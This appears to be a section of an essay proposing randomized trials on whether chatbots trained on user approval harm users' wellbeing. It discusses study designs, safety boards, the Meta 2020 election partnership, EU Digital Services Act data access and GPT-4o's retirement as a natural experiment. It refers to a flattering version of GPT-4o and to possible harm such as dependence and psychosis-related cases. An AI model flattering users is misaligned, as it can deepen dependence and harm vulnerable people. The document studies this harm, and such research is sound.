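*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts 451 days in which GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, but OpenAI altered it during that time. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers only the first 48 hours of reactions to GPT-5, because OpenAI kept changing the model without telling the public and outsiders could not know which version people were using. A company could avoid this problem by training every update twice, once with approval signals and once without, which would test a lasting policy instead of one particular model.

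Safety measures also complicate this. According to Wu, by late September 2025 ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. If both groups are switched to the same model whenever someone is in distress, the study can't compare the approval and plain models in the conversations where a bad reply could do the most damage. Turning the safeguard off for an experiment would be hard to defend, but if it stays on, the study can measure only the harm that gets past it.

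#### Can researchers assign a model they suspect of harm?

Companies already run similar tests. OpenAI, for example, tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on some of its users. If a company normally trains on approval, the proposed study would give some people a model without that training and leave the rest with the model they would have had anyway. Nyhan and colleagues took a similar approach on Facebook, where they only reduced exposure to like-minded posts.

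This argument is weaker for the part of the study that moves people onto the approval model, and it fails if the company already has good evidence that the model is dangerous. Medical researchers face the same problem, and they usually require that informed people still disagree about which treatment is better. They also appoint an independent board that can see the results by group and stop the trial. With 100,000 users per group, such a board could detect a doubling of psychosis-related cases within a week (roughly 140 cases against 70), but it would need months to detect a 10% rise.

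Researchers could exclude people with a history of psychosis to protect them, but these are the people most likely to be harmed, so a reassuring result would not apply to them. Consent is also a problem, because participants can agree to use a new chatbot themselves but cannot consent for relatives whom their use may affect.

### Company, joint and independent studies

Only the company can train both models, assign millions of people to them and count rare cases, but it also has the most to lose from the results. An outside team could train its own pair of models from a freely available one and recruit a few thousand people to use them, as Kirk and colleagues did with altered versions of Llama. It could freeze the models, question participants' relatives and publish whatever it found. But participants might keep using their usual chatbot for the conversations that matter to them, and the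 team could never recruit 2.35 million people.

A joint study seems the obvious compromise, and Meta's 2020 election project is the closest precedent. Michael Wagner spent more than 500 hours observing its meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team's staff. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". In an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), Wagner called it "independence by permission". He trusted the results but did not think the project should be a model for others.

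Several of his reasons apply directly to a chatbot trial:

- Meta did not let the academics invent new interventions. They could test a chronological feed, which it already knew how to provide, but not a new kind of ranking. A plain model trained for the study would be exactly the kind of thing Meta ruled out.
- The academics took no money from Meta, but Meta paid for the research, and they never had the raw data on individual users.
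- They did not always know what to ask for. One team requested data on who was connected to whom and was told no. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data of another kind had been available.
- Meta's researchers recommended finishing first the experiments that they thought least likely to show large effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so Wagner did not conclude that the motive was public relations.

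A contract could settle some of this in advance by specifying the plain model, the data each side gets and a single publication date for all the main outcomes. The 2020 project also kept Meta's executives from seeing results until a few weeks before publication, which protected the researchers from pressure. A chatbot trial would need an exception for the safety board, so that a dangerous model could be withdrawn before the results are published.

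#### What the law lets outsiders see

European law may soon give researchers some access to data without OpenAI's permission. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT would count as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to users' mental wellbeing. Researchers vetted by national authorities will also be able to request non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

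The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) gives the results of A/B tests as an example of data that researchers can request. A team might therefore ask OpenAI for the results of its test of the flattering GPT-4o update, if it still has them. But the law covers only data that a company already holds, so researchers cannot use it to order a new experiment or to get answers to questions that OpenAI never asked its users.

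It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. OpenAI qualified because 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, but most conversations do not need a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

The process is also slow. The authorities have 80 working days to decide on an application, and can take longer if they give reasons. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), researchers describe requesting data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They heard on 19 February 2026 that they had failed on five of seven counts, including saying too little about their independence from commercial interests. The European Commission reports that authorities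 across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for social media data.

### What the retirement of GPT-4o could show

A *natural experiment* is an event that changes some people's circumstances and not others', somewhat as random assignment would. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. If GPT-4o had been making these people lonelier or more dependent, they might have improved in the months after its removal compared with similar people who had already moved to newer models. OpenAI could check its records for this effect, and anyone who had surveyed both groups before the removal could survey them again.

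The result would be hard to interpret. GPT-4o had not been the default since August 2025, so those who still used it six months later had deliberately kept it. They probably differed from other users in ways that no survey would capture. They also had two weeks' notice, and may have begun changing their habits or grieving before the withdrawal. GPT-4o remained available to software developers, so the most determined users could keep using it through other apps.

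Several other things changed at about the same time. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and had promised to change ChatGPT's personality and "preachy" responses soon. It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, which would have disrupted a comparison group that used it. Valentine's Day fell the day after GPT-4o's removal, which could have affected answers to a before-and-after survey of loneliness.

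Losing the model may itself have been painful. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that users described an earlier switch away from GPT-4o as like losing a friend. If users felt worse in the week after losing the model, that could mean that GPT-4o had been good for them, or that they had become dependent on it. Only a longer follow-up could begin to separate the two. Even then, the test would compare GPT-4o with its successors, which differ from it in many ways besides their training on approval.

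The staggered retirement of GPT-4o looks more promising. Business and education customers kept the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so for seven weeks some people had access and others did not. But people who used a chatbot their employer had set up to draft reports are a poor comparison for people who confided in one every night.

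The first removal, in August 2025, came with very little warning, and in that respect it was more like an experiment. Most of the public evidence about it comes from upset users' posts. Naito found that 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English ones expressed attachment to the model, and Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. People who were indifferent or relieved had little reason to use that hashtag, so such collections can show why some users objected but not how the average user fared. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) at least compares Reddit threads about AI companions before and after the switch. Posts about model changes rose by 0.85 SD and creative posts fell by 0.69 SD, but these changes in what people discussed are little evidence of how they were doing.

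OpenAI could have learned much more by randomizing the date on which each user lost access to GPT-4o. Suppose it had removed the model for half of its remaining users in February and for the other half in April, and had surveyed 10,000 people in each half just before the second date. The minimum detectable effect would have been about 0.04 SD, and differences in personality, season and other updates would have affected both halves alike. OpenAI would have had to run GPT-4o for another seven weeks, as it was already doing for its business customers. Companies retire chat models several times a year and could run this experiment each time.
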